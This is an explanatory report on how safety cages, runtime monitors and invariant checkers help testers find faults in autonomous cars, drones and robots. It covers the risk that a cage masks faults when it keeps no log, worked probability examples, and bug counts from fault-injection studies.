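# Safety Cages and Safety Monitors as Aids to Finding Anomalies in Autonomous Vehicles and Drones

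## What safety cages and safety monitors are

Self-driving cars and autonomous drones depend on a controller, the software that reads the sensors many times a second and works out the next command for the pedals, steering or rotors. Engineers often add a second, much simpler piece of software to check that the vehicle stays within safe limits. Some of these checkers can overrule the controller, while others only report problems. They are meant to protect people while the vehicle is in use, but they can also leave records that show a tester that something went wrong in a run that ended without a crash.

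Take a car that follows another on a motorway. The gap is 20 metres and both cars are doing 30 metres per second, about 108 km/h. The controller is a neural network, a program that learned to drive from examples, and at this moment it outputs full acceleration. On an empty road that command would be harmless. Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues, in *Safe Deep Neural Network-driven Autonomous Vehicles Using Software Safety Cages*, use this contrast to explain a check that they placed between a network and the pedals. Their network outputs one number between −1 and 1, where a positive number presses the gas pedal and a negative one the brake. When the risk of a collision passes a threshold, the check sets a minimum amount of braking, and the car receives the smaller of the two numbers:

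command = min(network output, cage limit)

If the network outputs +1 and the limit is −0.4, the car receives the smaller number, −0.4, and brakes. If the network outputs −0.6, that is already below the limit, so the check changes nothing.

This kind of check is a safety cage, a component separate from the main controller that checks its commands and limits or replaces those that would leave a defined safe range. Each time the cage changes, blocks or replaces a command, it makes an intervention. A safety monitor checks the system's behaviour against safety conditions and reports violations, but never changes a command. If the car had a monitor instead of a cage, the full acceleration would reach the pedals and the car would close in on the one ahead, and whether they collided would depend on what the other driver did next.

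The two logs also differ. A well-kept cage log holds the time, the gap, the network's +1 command and the −0.4 that replaced it, so a tester can see that the controller produced a bad command. The monitor's log holds the time, the gap and the limit that the car broke, so the tester has evidence of the car's behaviour but still has to find out what caused it. If the car has neither component and the car ahead happens to speed up in time, the run ends without a crash and looks like a normal run.

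Writers in the field use these names loosely. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) list safety kernels, checkers, guardian agents, safety bags and emergency layers among the terms in use, and they apply "safety monitor" to a component that also triggers corrective action. Under the definitions above, a component that corrects commands is a cage. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) prefer "run time assurance" for all mechanisms that alter unsafe commands during operation.

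### Where the designs come from

Roboticists and aerospace engineers used safety cages before car makers took an interest in them. Kuutti and colleagues credit *Safe automotive software* (2011), by Heckemann, Gesell and colleagues, with suggesting them for complex driving software. At the time, ISO 26262, a safety standard for the electronics and software in road vehicles, was about to be introduced, and it placed new demands on driver-assistance systems that influence a car's motion by themselves. Heckemann and colleagues argued that such a system can be very hard or even impossible to certify if it relies on complex algorithms. They proposed an architecture with adaptive software safety cages, which engineers could formally verify, meaning prove mathematically that the software meets its specification. This verification, together with combined data from several sensors, would let them relax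 the safety requirements on the control software itself. The cages are adaptive in that their limits change with the situation. For example, a cage might allow full acceleration on an empty road but forbid it close behind another car.

That argument was about certification. The proof of safety can rest on a small program that people can fully check, instead of a large one that they can't. How often the large program errs is therefore secondary for certification, though it is the main concern for a tester.

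An older design called Simplex uses the same idea; Hobbs and colleagues cite reports on it from as early as 1995. Simplex has a complex controller that performs well but that nobody has fully verified, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a switch between them. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Its originator, the computer scientist Lui Sha, explains it with a sorting problem in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). Programmers have a slow sorting program that they have proved correct and a fast one that they cannot verify. They let the fast program rearrange the items on a list but never add, delete or alter one. A short routine checks whether the output is in order, and a timer runs alongside. If the fast program finishes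 late or gets the order wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead. The final answer is therefore correct whatever is inside the fast program.

Driving and flying allow no such check, because there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha instead checks whether the vehicle would still be within its stability margin after executing the command. If it would, the command goes through, even if it is wrong. He gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight software is complex, while its secondary controller is based on the well-understood control laws of the 747. Under the normal software, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise. This matters for testing because a Simplex switch does not react to a faulty command while the vehicle remains recoverable, so the switch's log does not record such a fault, however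 often it recurs.

*Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) describes a later version of the design that relies on checks during operation instead of requiring engineers to verify the backup controller before deployment.

An enforcer checks commands one at a time and needs no second controller. De Niza, Andersson and Moreno, in *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, define it as a component that passes safe outputs and replaces unsafe ones. In each control period, it takes the vehicle's state and the command, and looks up which commands the designers have approved for that state. If the command is approved, the enforcer passes it unchanged; otherwise it sends any one of the approved commands instead. Their running example is a drone that must stay inside a geofence, a virtual boundary, and the simplest safe command for it is to hover.

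A command can also be unsafe because it comes too late. De Niza and colleagues therefore add a temporal enforcer, which orders the drone to hover if no command has arrived just before the deadline. They tested both enforcers on a small Parrot drone, with a person using an Xbox controller in place of an unpredictable learned program. The temporal enforcer was necessary because the other enforcer's solver sometimes took too long to check a command, and only the automatic hover kept the drone inside the fence.

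### Why the check is separate

Independence is meant to keep a fault in the controller from also disabling the check. Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part always runs on time. The timing requirement matters because, if both programs share a processor, a controller stuck in a loop can use up the computing time the check needs without changing its code.

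Aviation engineers also build the two parts to different standards. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, describe a typical arrangement in which the monitor meets level A, the strictest grade of development rigour in civil aviation, while the complex function it checks meets only level C. They doubt that this arrangement carries over easily to machine learning. Engineers would have to show that the monitor correctly detects every failure condition of the learned function under all operating conditions, and many monitors for unfamiliar inputs are themselves learned programs.

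Sharing sensors makes the cage less independent of the network, which matters for testing because the cage can miss errors caused by bad sensor data. Suppose the car in the opening case has one radar, and it reports a gap of 60 metres when the true gap is 20. The network accelerates. The cage divides 60 metres by 30 metres per second, gets a safe-looking two seconds, and passes the command. The log stays empty because both programs used the same false reading. Fenn and colleagues discuss one remedy, which is to give the monitor a separate sensing channel. The monitor can then check whether the vehicle is still inside its operational design domain, the conditions such as roads, weather and speeds in which the designers meant it to operate. It can flag, for example, a vision system that was trained in bright light and is now working at dusk.

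They also report an objection from proponents of a rival architecture, who argue that the monitor should use the same inputs as the main system because the main system's perception is bound to be more capable. For finding faults, a separate sensor still seems the better choice. If it is poor, it produces false alarms that a tester can investigate and dismiss, whereas a monitor that shares the main system's blind spot raises no alarm to investigate.

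### From signal to record

A cage or monitor relies on the signals it observes. The cages of Kuutti and colleagues use the distance to the car ahead, the vehicle's own speed and the closing speed, which is the difference between the two speeds. They divide the distance by the vehicle's own speed to get time headway, and by the closing speed to get time-to-collision. A geofence uses the drone's position, which outdoors usually comes from satellite navigation. De Niza and colleagues used six motion-capture cameras in a laboratory. A tilt limit caps how far a drone may lean before it risks losing lift and control. It uses the angles of roll and pitch, which the drone estimates from its gyroscopes and accelerometers.

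A program cannot directly evaluate a goal such as "do not hit anyone", so engineers turn it into a safety condition that a program can compute. Ferreira and colleagues describe how engineers do this for an industrial robot, by comparing its braking distance with the distance to any obstacle its laser senses. A computable condition that must hold throughout a run is called a safety invariant. For a rectangular geofence, the invariant is that the drone's coordinates stay between the corners. For a tilt limit, it might be that neither roll nor pitch exceeds 35 degrees.

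A cage that waits for the vehicle to break such a condition acts too late. Hobbs and colleagues imagine a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has hit nothing yet, but no braking can save it. With speed v, distance to the wall d and maximum deceleration a, the car can stop in time only if

v² ≤ 2ad

At 100 miles per hour (44.7 metres per second), stopping takes about 125 metres with hard braking of 8 metres per second squared. Designers therefore set the threshold for action well inside the true limit. De Niza and colleagues move their geofence inward by the distance the drone's inertia carries it after the correction begins, plus the distance it can fly between two checks. If those are 2 metres and 0.5 metres, the enforcer acts 2.5 metres from the fence. A tilt limit needs a similar allowance, since a drone that is rolling fast keeps rolling briefly after the rotors start to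 counter it.

The decision rule determines when the component intervenes and when it stops. It may compare the vehicle's state with a region that engineers calculated in advance, or it may simulate the recovery manoeuvre at every step and intervene when recovery is about to become impossible. For example, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares its predicted recovery path with a terrain map and pulls an F-16 fighter out of a dive when the pilot does not.

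Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched cages, which return control as soon as the danger condition clears, from latched ones, which keep control until a separate release condition is met. Near the boundary, an unlatched cage can switch on and off rapidly. If a side wind keeps pushing a drone against its geofence, an unlatched cage might log forty interventions where a latched one would log one, so a tester who counts interventions has to know which kind of cage was used. Similarly, if a gust tips a drone to 36 degrees for a fiftieth of a second, someone has to decide whether the monitor should count that as a violation.

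A monitor responds by raising an alarm or writing a line to a file. A cage can respond in more ways, depending on the vehicle. The car brakes. The drone at its geofence hovers or turns back inside, but an aeroplane has to circle because it cannot hover. A cage for tilt can clip the requested angle to the limit or hand control to a simple program that levels the drone. Any response can itself cause harm, and the developers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. For example, the automatic manoeuvre must not start during aerial refuelling.

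The record comes last. A cage that overrides a command protects the car equally well whether or not it records the override, though the Auto GCAS requirements include recording data about every activation. The cage is useful to a tester only if it keeps a record, because a cage that prevents the visible consequence of a fault without recording it hides the fault, an effect known as masking. A useful entry for the geofence contains the position, the heading that the controller requested and the command that the drone received instead. For the tilt limit, it contains the requested and permitted angles. A tester who has only "intervention, 14:32:07" knows that the cage intervened and when, but has to guess the rest.

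### Faults, anomalies, unsafe states and crashes

Testers need to distinguish four terms that people often use interchangeably. A fault is a defect in the system, such as a line of code that treats a missing distance measurement as "no car ahead". This fault can stay in the software for years without effect, until a measurement goes missing when there is a car ahead.

An anomaly is behaviour or input that departs from a specification or from what was normal in reference data. It need not be dangerous. A car driving in snow for the first time receives camera images unlike anything in its training data, but the drive is still safe if the car recognises the road and keeps a wide gap. Ferreira and colleagues note that some data unfamiliar to perception software are harmless, while some familiar data lead to dangerous errors.

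An unsafe state violates a stated safety condition, whether or not a crash follows. Some unsafe states look normal. For example, two cars may travel down a motorway at a steady 30 metres per second, 10 metres apart. Because the closing speed is zero, a time-to-collision check raises no alarm. But the time headway is a third of a second, and if the car in front brakes hard, the one behind will hit it. Kuutti and colleagues used both measures in their cages because of cases like this. An anomaly detector with a lot of tailgating in its reference data would have no basis for flagging this one.

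A crash is the physical event, here the rear car striking the front one. It is the easiest of the four to detect and the last to occur. A fault may never lead to an unsafe state, and an unsafe state may pass without a crash, so a tester who looks only for crashes sees a small and rather arbitrary sample of the vehicle's problems.

### How testers judge a run

The system under test is the vehicle, drone or program whose behaviour a test examines. The test oracle is the rule or program that decides whether a run passed or failed. The simplest oracle fails a run if the vehicle hits something. A safety monitor can serve as a stricter oracle by failing any run that breaks a safety invariant, and a cage's interventions can be used in the same way. Mauritz's dissertation on autonomous vehicles extends this idea beyond the test phase, using runtime monitoring to check whether a vehicle meets its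 requirements and stays within the limits that engineers verified in simulation.

To check whether an oracle works, testers need runs in which they already know something is wrong. They create these runs by fault injection, which means deliberately feeding the system wrong data or adding a defect, such as freezing a drone's altitude reading for three seconds. They then observe how the system responds and whether the oracle catches the fault.

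Precision and recall measure how well a monitor detects problems. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real problems that raise an alarm. Suppose testers run 1,000 simulated flights and inject a fault that causes a real problem in 40 of them. The monitor raises an alarm in 50 flights, 30 of which are among the 40. Its precision is 30 out of 50, or 60 per cent, and its recall is 30 out of 40, or 75 per cent. Both figures are needed because a monitor that raised an alarm on every flight would have perfect recall but only 4 per cent precision, so its alarms would not help testers find the problems.

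Precision is hard to achieve because real problems are rare. In the same example, the monitor gave a false alarm on only 20 of 960 sound flights, about 2 per cent, yet two in every five of its alarms were false. How much false alarms matter depends on who has to respond to them. In a study for Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. A tester at a desk can tolerate many more, as long as each alarm takes little effort to check.

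Showing that a cage or monitor was worth adding requires judging the same tests with and without its records, to see whether the records help testers find faults they would otherwise miss. High recall alone is not enough, because the flagged runs may be ones in which the vehicle also crashed, and any tester would have noticed those.

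## Why a safety feature can reveal a fault or hide it

Testers who use a safety monitor may find more faults in the same number of runs than testers who wait for a crash, because a faulty vehicle enters unsafe states more often than it crashes, and a monitor can recognise those states. The size of the benefit depends on quantities that testers can rarely measure directly, and sometimes there is no benefit.

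Two things have to happen before a test finds a fault. As Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011) explain in *Better Testing Through Oracle Selection*, the test has to bring the software into a state where the fault shows, and the oracle has to check a variable that the fault has affected. Let p be the chance that the fault shows in a given run, and d the chance that testers notice it when it does. A single run then reveals the fault with probability pd and misses it with probability 1 − pd. If the runs are independent, the chance that all N of them miss it is (1 − pd)^N, so

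P(found in N runs) = 1 − (1 − pd)^N

In an invented example, a fault in a car's software causes an unsafe state in 1 run of 200, and 1 in 20 of those states ends in a crash. The testers do 1,000 runs. If they look only for crashes, d is 1/20, so their chance of finding the fault is 1 in 4,000 on each run and about 22 per cent over all 1,000. If they use a monitor that flags 90 per cent of unsafe states, d is 0.9 and the chance over all 1,000 runs rises to about 99 per cent. In both cases the car enters the unsafe state about five times per 1,000 runs, and the monitor changes only how likely the testers are to notice.

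The formula holds only if the runs are independent. If a simulator always plays out a scenario the same way, a thousand repeats of that scenario count as one run, because the repeats can't reveal a fault that the first run didn't.

### How common unsafe states are

If the safety condition is good, a vehicle can't crash without first violating it, so unsafe states are at least as common as crashes. How much a monitor helps testers find the fault depends on how much more common they are. The example assumes 20 unsafe states for every crash. If every unsafe state ended in a crash, testers could find this fault just as well without a monitor.

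Crashes alone may be enough to show that an immature vehicle has a fault, even without a safety monitor. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested a learned driving program in the CARLA simulator at five stages of its training. In the lightest traffic tested, even the best version crashed 0.29 times per kilometre when it drove without a monitor. At that rate, the chance of at least one crash in ten kilometres is roughly 95 per cent.

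Monitors are more useful later, when the obvious faults are gone. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis et al., 2004) describes most of the faults that remain in large, complex software as "elusive". They show only under rare combinations of internal state and outside requests, and can be very hard to reproduce. For such a fault p is tiny, so testers need to notice the few runs in which it does show.

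A fault causes an error, meaning a wrong internal state, and the error causes a failure only if it spreads to the output. A monitor that measures the gap to the next car checks only the last step in this chain. If the software computes a wrong speed for the car ahead but never acts on it, the gap stays normal and the monitor records nothing.

### How well a monitor recognises them

In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) argue that a conventional monitor for a self-driving car can't meet three goals at once: being simple enough to verify, intervening only when necessary, and keeping the car safe across a wide range of ordinary conditions. A monitor could prevent every collision by never letting the car move, or avoid all needless interventions by doing nothing, but neither approach would achieve both.

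Their argument concerns monitors that intervene, which this report calls cages. If a monitor only writes to a file, testers can accept more needless alarms in exchange for simplicity and broad coverage, though they must spend time checking those alarms.

Suppose that the monitor in the example also flags 2 per cent of healthy runs. About 995 of the 1,000 runs are healthy, so testers should expect about 20 false alarms and 4.5 true ones, a precision of about 18 per cent. They would have to open about 24 recordings to find the four or five that matter, which is tolerable if each one takes ten minutes. If they lose patience and check only a random half of the recordings, d falls by about half and the chance of finding the fault drops to about 90 per cent.

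Testers also need to know what a figure like 2 per cent is a percentage of. The monitor that Terrosi and colleagues used gave false alarms in 0.4 to 1 per cent of the moments when the car was safe, and the simulation ran at ten steps per second. If each step counts as one check, even 0.5 per cent means an average of three false alarms per minute. Unless those alarms bunch together, nearly every run of a few minutes will contain at least one, and a tester who reviews every flagged run will have to review almost all of them.

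A tester might not consider some of those alerts false. Terrosi and colleagues counted any alert more than two seconds before a crash as a false alarm, because the car did not yet need to brake. That makes sense for a component that controls the brakes, but if a car follows too closely for ten seconds before it crashes, a tester would want to know that it was unsafe for the full ten seconds.

### Whether the same runs reveal more faults

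Staats and colleagues measured what a more thorough oracle adds, using four Rockwell Collins avionics programs from a cockpit display system and a flight guidance system. They made 200 copies of each program with one planted fault per copy, discarded the copies whose fault could never affect the output, and ran up to 1,000 random tests on the rest. One oracle compared only the program's outputs with the correct values, while the more thorough one also compared every internal variable.

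The fuller oracle found up to 27 per cent more faults with small sets of tests, but with 1,000 tests its advantage was below 10 per cent for all four programs. The formula predicts this, because with enough runs even an oracle with a low d will catch most faults. In the invented example, 20,000 runs would also give testers who look only for crashes a 99 per cent chance. A monitor is therefore most useful where runs are expensive, as with real vehicles, and less useful where a simulator can produce thousands overnight.

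The benefit also varied widely between programs. For one part of the display software, 200 tests that checked 60 per cent of the internal variables found about as many faults as 800 tests that checked only the outputs. For the other part, 800 tests that checked only the outputs found more faults than 600 tests that checked every variable. Many internal variables revealed no additional faults, and those that did rarely revealed the same ones. A long list of safety invariants therefore doesn't guarantee a high d, because much depends on which variables the invariants cover.

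These percentages don't carry over to vehicles, because Staats and colleagues had the correct value of every variable at every step, which nobody has for a car in traffic. A rule about the minimum gap is a much weaker check, because it can't detect errors that leave the gap wide enough.

### Masking

A cage can make a fault harder to find than having no safety feature at all. Suppose the testers in the example replace the monitor with a cage that prevents 90 per cent of the crashes and keeps no record. The fault still shows in 1 run in 200, but only 1 in 200 of those runs now ends in a crash. The chance of finding the fault in 1,000 runs is about 2.5 per cent, compared with 22 per cent with no safety feature.

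Avižienis and colleagues describe the same effect in systems that rely on spare components. If three computers vote on every command and one breaks, the other two outvote it and the output stays correct, but the system has lost its protection against the next failure. Masking the fault in this way can conceal that loss until it becomes fatal, so practical designs generally add error detection. A cage without a log lacks error detection, so its controller could get worse with every software update while the car seemed to drive as well as ever, until the car met a situation that the cage couldn't handle.

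Adding a separate monitor may not solve this. A cage that keeps a drone inside its geofence also prevents the rule violation that the monitor would detect. If the cage in the example prevents 90 per cent of the unsafe states themselves, a monitor that flags 90 per cent of the rest has only about a 36 per cent chance of finding the fault.

Logging every intervention restores the information. If the cage intervenes on 90 per cent of the occasions when the fault would have caused an unsafe state, and testers read every log entry, then d returns to 0.9. The testers learn as much about whether the fault exists as they did from the monitor, with fewer crashes. The last column of the table gives the number of runs they would need for a 95 per cent chance of finding the fault.

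| What testers rely on | Chance of noticing the fault when it shows (d) | Chance of finding it in 1,000 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes, no safety feature | 5% | 22% | about 12,000 |
| Alarms from a monitor | 90% | 99% | about 665 |
| Crashes, with a cage that keeps no record | 0.5% | 2.5% | about 120,000 |
| A log of every intervention | 90% | 99% | about 665 |

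The log also helps testers judge what kind of fault they have. Avižienis and colleagues note that an error that keeps recurring does not come from an intermittent fault. If a cage corrects the steering at the same bend on every lap, testers can probably reproduce the problem and trace it, but they may never again see a correction that happened once in a thousand runs.

*Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (2021) lists several uses for rules that software checks while a vehicle is driving. These checks can warn a human operator or trigger an automatic safety function, and developers can use the same warnings as feedback for the next version.

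Developers who judge a cage only by the protection it gives could overlook masking. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin et al., 2022) proposes measuring the safety that a monitor adds, the hazard that remains and how much the monitor reduces the system's performance. The cage without a log could do well on all three because it prevents most of the crashes. None of these measures includes the number of faults that testers discovered, so a team that wants that number has to count them separately.

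### Wrong conditions, shared sensors and altered runs

The worked example has one fault and one value of d, but real software has many faults, and d can be high for some and zero for others. If a monitor always catches nine kinds of fault and never catches a tenth, its average d is 0.9, but it will miss the tenth kind however many extra runs are done.

One reason a safety monitor may report no faults is that its safety condition is wrong or incomplete. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an emergency braking system that should stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for a moving vehicle. A laser measures the distance to an obstacle but can't distinguish between the two, so a rule based on the laser alone must treat them alike. Requiring a full stop for every obstacle makes the car nearly unusable in traffic. A camera image shows the difference, but nobody can write a useful rule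 about raw pixel values.

Checking only the controller's commands causes a related problem. Fenn and colleagues point out that someone then has to define which outputs are safe without considering the inputs that led to them. Full acceleration, for instance, is fine on an empty road.

The choice of condition can change a vehicle's test result. Evans, Soffa and Elbaum (2020) found in *A Language for Autonomous Vehicles Testing Oracles* that existing oracles, the rules for judging a test, may rank the same driving systems in significantly different orders. A system may therefore pass partly because of the rules its testers chose.

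A monitor can also miss a fault when it shares a sensor with the controller, as with the earlier radar that overstated the gap. If the fault in the worked example were of this kind, the monitor would not help, and the testers would again have a 22 per cent chance of finding the fault through a crash. A cage with the same radar would never intervene, so it would not mask the fault either. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which a single cause defeats components that were supposed to fail independently.

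Terrosi and colleagues reduced this risk by giving their safety component a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, which the controller did not use. Separate sensors can still fail together, for example in thick fog. In a simulator, testers can avoid the problem by giving the monitor the true position of every object, which the simulator already tracks. No such reference exists on the road, and Ferreira and colleagues conclude that teams have to record all the sensor data and label it afterwards. A monitor that uses true positions in simulation may therefore have a much higher d than the version that goes into the car.

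The value of d can also change when the controller changes. Terrosi and colleagues measured coverage, the share of the controller's crashes that their safety component prevented. In the lightest traffic, coverage was 0.76 for an early version of the controller and 0.57 for the last one. With more training, the controller caused fewer dangerous situations, but a larger share of those that remained were too hard for the safety component to handle.

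With twice as many vehicles on the road, the last version crashed 26 per cent less often than the early one when run alone, but 18 per cent more often with the safety component active. The authors take this as proof that the effect can occur, but don't expect the numbers to hold for real cars. Coverage counts prevented crashes and d counts noticed faults, but the same reasoning applies to both, so testers who measured d for one version of a controller should not assume the same value for the next.

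When a cage intervenes, it also changes the rest of the run. Suppose it brakes two minutes into a twenty-minute drive, so the car reaches the next junction four seconds later. The pedestrian who would have stepped out in front of it has already crossed, and a fault in the pedestrian detector goes unnoticed. Hard braking can also cause accidents such as rear-end collisions, which Terrosi and colleagues describe as frequent in road tests of some autonomous vehicles. But a car without a cage may crash at two minutes, ending the test before any faults can appear in the remaining eighteen.

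### Cage off, cage observing, cage intervening

Testers can run the same vehicle with the cage switched off, with the cage observing but unable to act, or with the cage intervening and keeping a log.

With the cage off, testers see what the controller does alone. This matters particularly for controllers that learned to drive or fly with a cage in place. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) examines programs that learn by trial and reward while a safety layer corrects them, and it warns that such training always carries a risk of dependence on the layer. A drone might learn to fly straight at its geofence because the cage has always turned it back. With the cage on, the drone would stay inside the fence, and a tester who watched only its position would see nothing wrong. However, a test with the cage off can't show whether the cage would have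 helped, and it is dangerous with a real vehicle.

A cage that only observes acts as a monitor: it records the command it would have sent but lets the controller's command through unchanged. Testers can compare this log with what happened to count both false alarms and missed dangers. The comparison is easiest to interpret up to the first entry. After that, the car continues without intervention, so many later entries may follow from one mistake that an active cage would have corrected. The log also can't show whether an intervention would have worked. Terrosi and colleagues distinguish between failing to detect an obstacle and detecting it but crashing anyway, and an observing cage gives direct evidence only of failures to detect.

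When the cage intervenes, testers see how the complete vehicle behaves, including any harm that the cage causes, and the run can continue after the first serious mistake. But they can't tell from the log alone whether a particular intervention was necessary or how many crashes the cage prevented, because the log doesn't show what would have happened without the interventions.

Terrosi and colleagues avoided this problem by combining the arrangements. They drove each version of the controller through 2,400 simulated scenarios without protection, until it crashed or reached its destination, and recorded its actions. Then they replayed those actions with the safety component switched on but disconnected from the brakes, and recorded its alerts. When a replay came within two seconds of a crash, they connected the brakes. Two seconds was long enough because the car could not exceed 50 km/h. Repeating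 the drive with the brakes connected throughout might not have worked, because an early false alarm could have slowed the car so much that it never met the hazard.

With this method, every prevented crash is one that the researchers had already seen happen. However, they acknowledge that the safety component had no chance to cause a crash by braking needlessly earlier in the run. The method also depends on a simulator that can repeat a drive exactly, because other drivers on a real road will not behave the same way twice. Testers who have only a road log can try to rebuild the seconds before an intervention in a simulator and let the car continue without its cage, but the result will be no more reliable than the simulated traffic.

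## Fault injection with invariant checkers and external monitors

In studies between 2014 and 2021, researchers connected with Carnegie Mellon University used fault injection and safety monitors on ground vehicles, drones and other robots. These studies are the main source of figures on how many bugs testers would miss without checking safety invariants.

The simpler alternative is to look for software crashes, in which a program stops with an error. These don't always coincide with collisions. A car may roll safely to a halt after its planning program crashes, or drive into a wall while every program on board runs normally.

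### Listening on the vehicle's network

A vehicle's components exchange messages over an internal network, and a monitor can read those messages without being part of any component. In *Monitor Based Oracles for Cyber-Physical System Testing*, Kane, Fuhrman and Koopman (2014) used an external monitor that relied only on messages the vehicle already sent. They applied it to a hardware-in-the-loop simulator, in which real control hardware operates a simulated vehicle, and to logs from a prototype vehicle.

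The monitor served as a partial test oracle. It can fail a run that breaks one of its rules, but a run that breaks none may still be wrong in a way the rules don't cover. It also has no access to the components' internal state, so it can't detect an internal error until that error changes a message.

In return, an outside test team can check software without its source code, which the team may never receive. *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, 2018) cites the 2014 study as evidence that monitoring messages can reveal faults without any change to the source code.

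Many safety rules involve time. For example, a robot must come to a full stop within two seconds of someone pressing the emergency brake. To check this rule, a monitor has to keep the brake message in memory until the robot stops or the two seconds run out. *A Case Study on Runtime Monitoring of an Autonomous Research Vehicle* (2015), by Kane, Chowdhury and colleagues, presents EgMon, an algorithm that checks such rules when they are written in a formal logic. Run on test logs from an autonomous research vehicle, EgMon detected violations of several safety requirements. Kane's dissertation, *Runtime Monitoring for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2015), also describes replaying logs from a vehicle network in real time to show that the monitor was fast enough.

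### Corrupting the messages

Hutchison and colleagues describe the wider testing programme. Their tool, Automated Stress Testing for Autonomy Architectures (ASTAA), changes messages while the system is running. A test case might set the speed field of every position message to −1 between the 12th and the 15th second. The bad values come from a dictionary of those that tend to break software, such as the largest integer a computer can store, or NaN ("not a number"), the result of an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero.

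All other messages pass through unaltered, because many faults show only when the system is already doing something. Of the 133 bugs the team could classify this way, 74 needed normal messages before the bad one, after it, or both. One bug in a robotic vehicle appeared only in reverse gear.

ASTAA can work on a live system, where the vehicle reacts to the bad value and its sensors measure the result. Replaying a recording with altered values is much simpler, but the recorded sensor readings don't change when the software behaves differently. A replay can show that a planner produced a dangerous command, but not where the vehicle would have ended up. The team used replay for parts without feedback, such as planners. They found more than half of the project's bugs by testing subsystems separately.

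Over five years they tested 17 systems, and they analysed more than 150 bugs from 11 projects. About 69 per cent of those bugs were found because a program crashed or hung (stopped responding). That share depends partly on how often safety rules had been written down, so it does not show that invariants are a minor addition. Most of the systems came without a safety specification, and in those, testers could find only crashes and hangs. In one system with a specification, 64 per cent of the bugs broke a safety rule without any crash or hang.

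Testers can write some of the invariants themselves. The team inferred invariants from documentation and used them to find 19 bugs, most of which the developers then fixed.

A cage on the input side could take the form of a wrapper, a small piece of code that checks incoming values and removes or corrects bad ones before a component uses them. From the same data, the team judged that wrappers checking single values would have prevented 58 of the bugs, and wrappers checking whether several values agree would have prevented another 40. They judged that neither kind would have prevented the remaining 14. A wrapper that corrects bad values without reporting them would also hide their cause, and the team recommends that components report their errors and never fail or restart silently.

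### The rules that the checkers applied

In *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems*, Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues (2021) counted the bugs that testers would have missed if they had checked only for software crashes. The researchers replayed messages recorded during a demonstration or an ordinary software test, with some of the values altered. They recorded the system's response in a new log, which the checkers used to determine whether an invariant had failed.

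The checker can test timing rules using only the timestamps on the messages. Where the documentation gave no limit, the testers could estimate one from normal behaviour, for instance three times the longest normal interval. If a planner normally sends a message at least every 0.1 seconds, the checker would flag a gap of more than 0.3 seconds. A vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second covers 4.5 metres in that time. The testers found possible infinite loops in one ground vehicle's software by using an estimated limit of this kind.

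Joint-angle rules compare each joint with the range in the manual. On Fetch, a warehouse robot, malformed values in one message made the arm bend several joints too far. Self-collision takes more work to check, because testers must draw a box around each part of the robot and use a simulator to check whether any overlap. An invalid joystick message made the arm of another robot, the Niryo One, hit the robot's own body.

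### Two speed checks that fail

A speed limit is probably the simplest safety invariant, yet several of the systems failed to enforce it correctly. Hutchison and colleagues describe a robot that checked whether its current speed exceeded a limit. In many programming languages any comparison with NaN is false, so when the speed was NaN the check never detected a violation, and the robot sped up indefinitely.

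Zizyte and colleagues found that NaN or negative speed commands broke the speed limit in multiple systems. They suspect a naive check, which they print as "not (speed < limit)". That can't be quite right for NaN, because the printed check would raise an alarm, as the table shows for a limit of 5 metres per second. The check "speed > limit" would let NaN through.

| Speed | Alarm if speed > limit | Alarm if not (speed < limit) |
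|---|---|---|
| 7 | yes | yes |
| NaN | no | yes |
| −8 (reversing) | no | no |

Neither form catches the reversing vehicle, because −8 is less than 5. This was the reverse-gear bug, in which the software compared the speed with the limit without first taking its absolute value. A sound check takes the absolute value first and raises an alarm unless the result is confirmed to be within the limit, so NaN raises an alarm too. The person who writes the test's invariant checker can make the same mistake as the person who wrote the controller, and then both programs will accept the same bad value.

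The other finding concerns direction. Software often stores velocity as two numbers, one for each horizontal axis, and it's easy to check each number against the limit separately. The actual speed is the length of the combined vector:

speed = √(vx² + vy²)

With a limit of 5 metres per second, a drone that moves at 4 along both axes passes the check on each axis, but its speed is about 5.7. At 5 along both axes, its speed is 7.1, which is 41 per cent over the limit, and it would need twice the distance to stop because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Zizyte and colleagues found this error in ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot for drones, by applying a correct rule to an ordinary flight log, without injecting any fault.

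### What the bug counts show

Zizyte and colleagues report results for nine systems. Five are proprietary, and confidentiality kept the descriptions short.

| System | Bugs found | Found only with invariants |
|---|---|---|
| A, unmanned ground vehicle | 27 | 22 |
| B, search and rescue robot | 2 | 1 |
| C, robotics middleware | 8 | 4 |
| D, robotics middleware | 1 | 1 |
| E, human assistance robot | 3 | 1 |
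| ArduPilot, drone autopilot | 16 | 2 |
| Fetch, warehouse robot | 12 | 4 |
| TurtleBot, small rover | 5 | 2 |
| Niryo One, robot arm | 1 | 1 |

The rows add up to 75 bugs, 38 of which (51 per cent) would have gone unnoticed without an invariant checker. System A accounts for more than half of the 38. If System A is excluded, the share falls to 16 of 48, or one in three.

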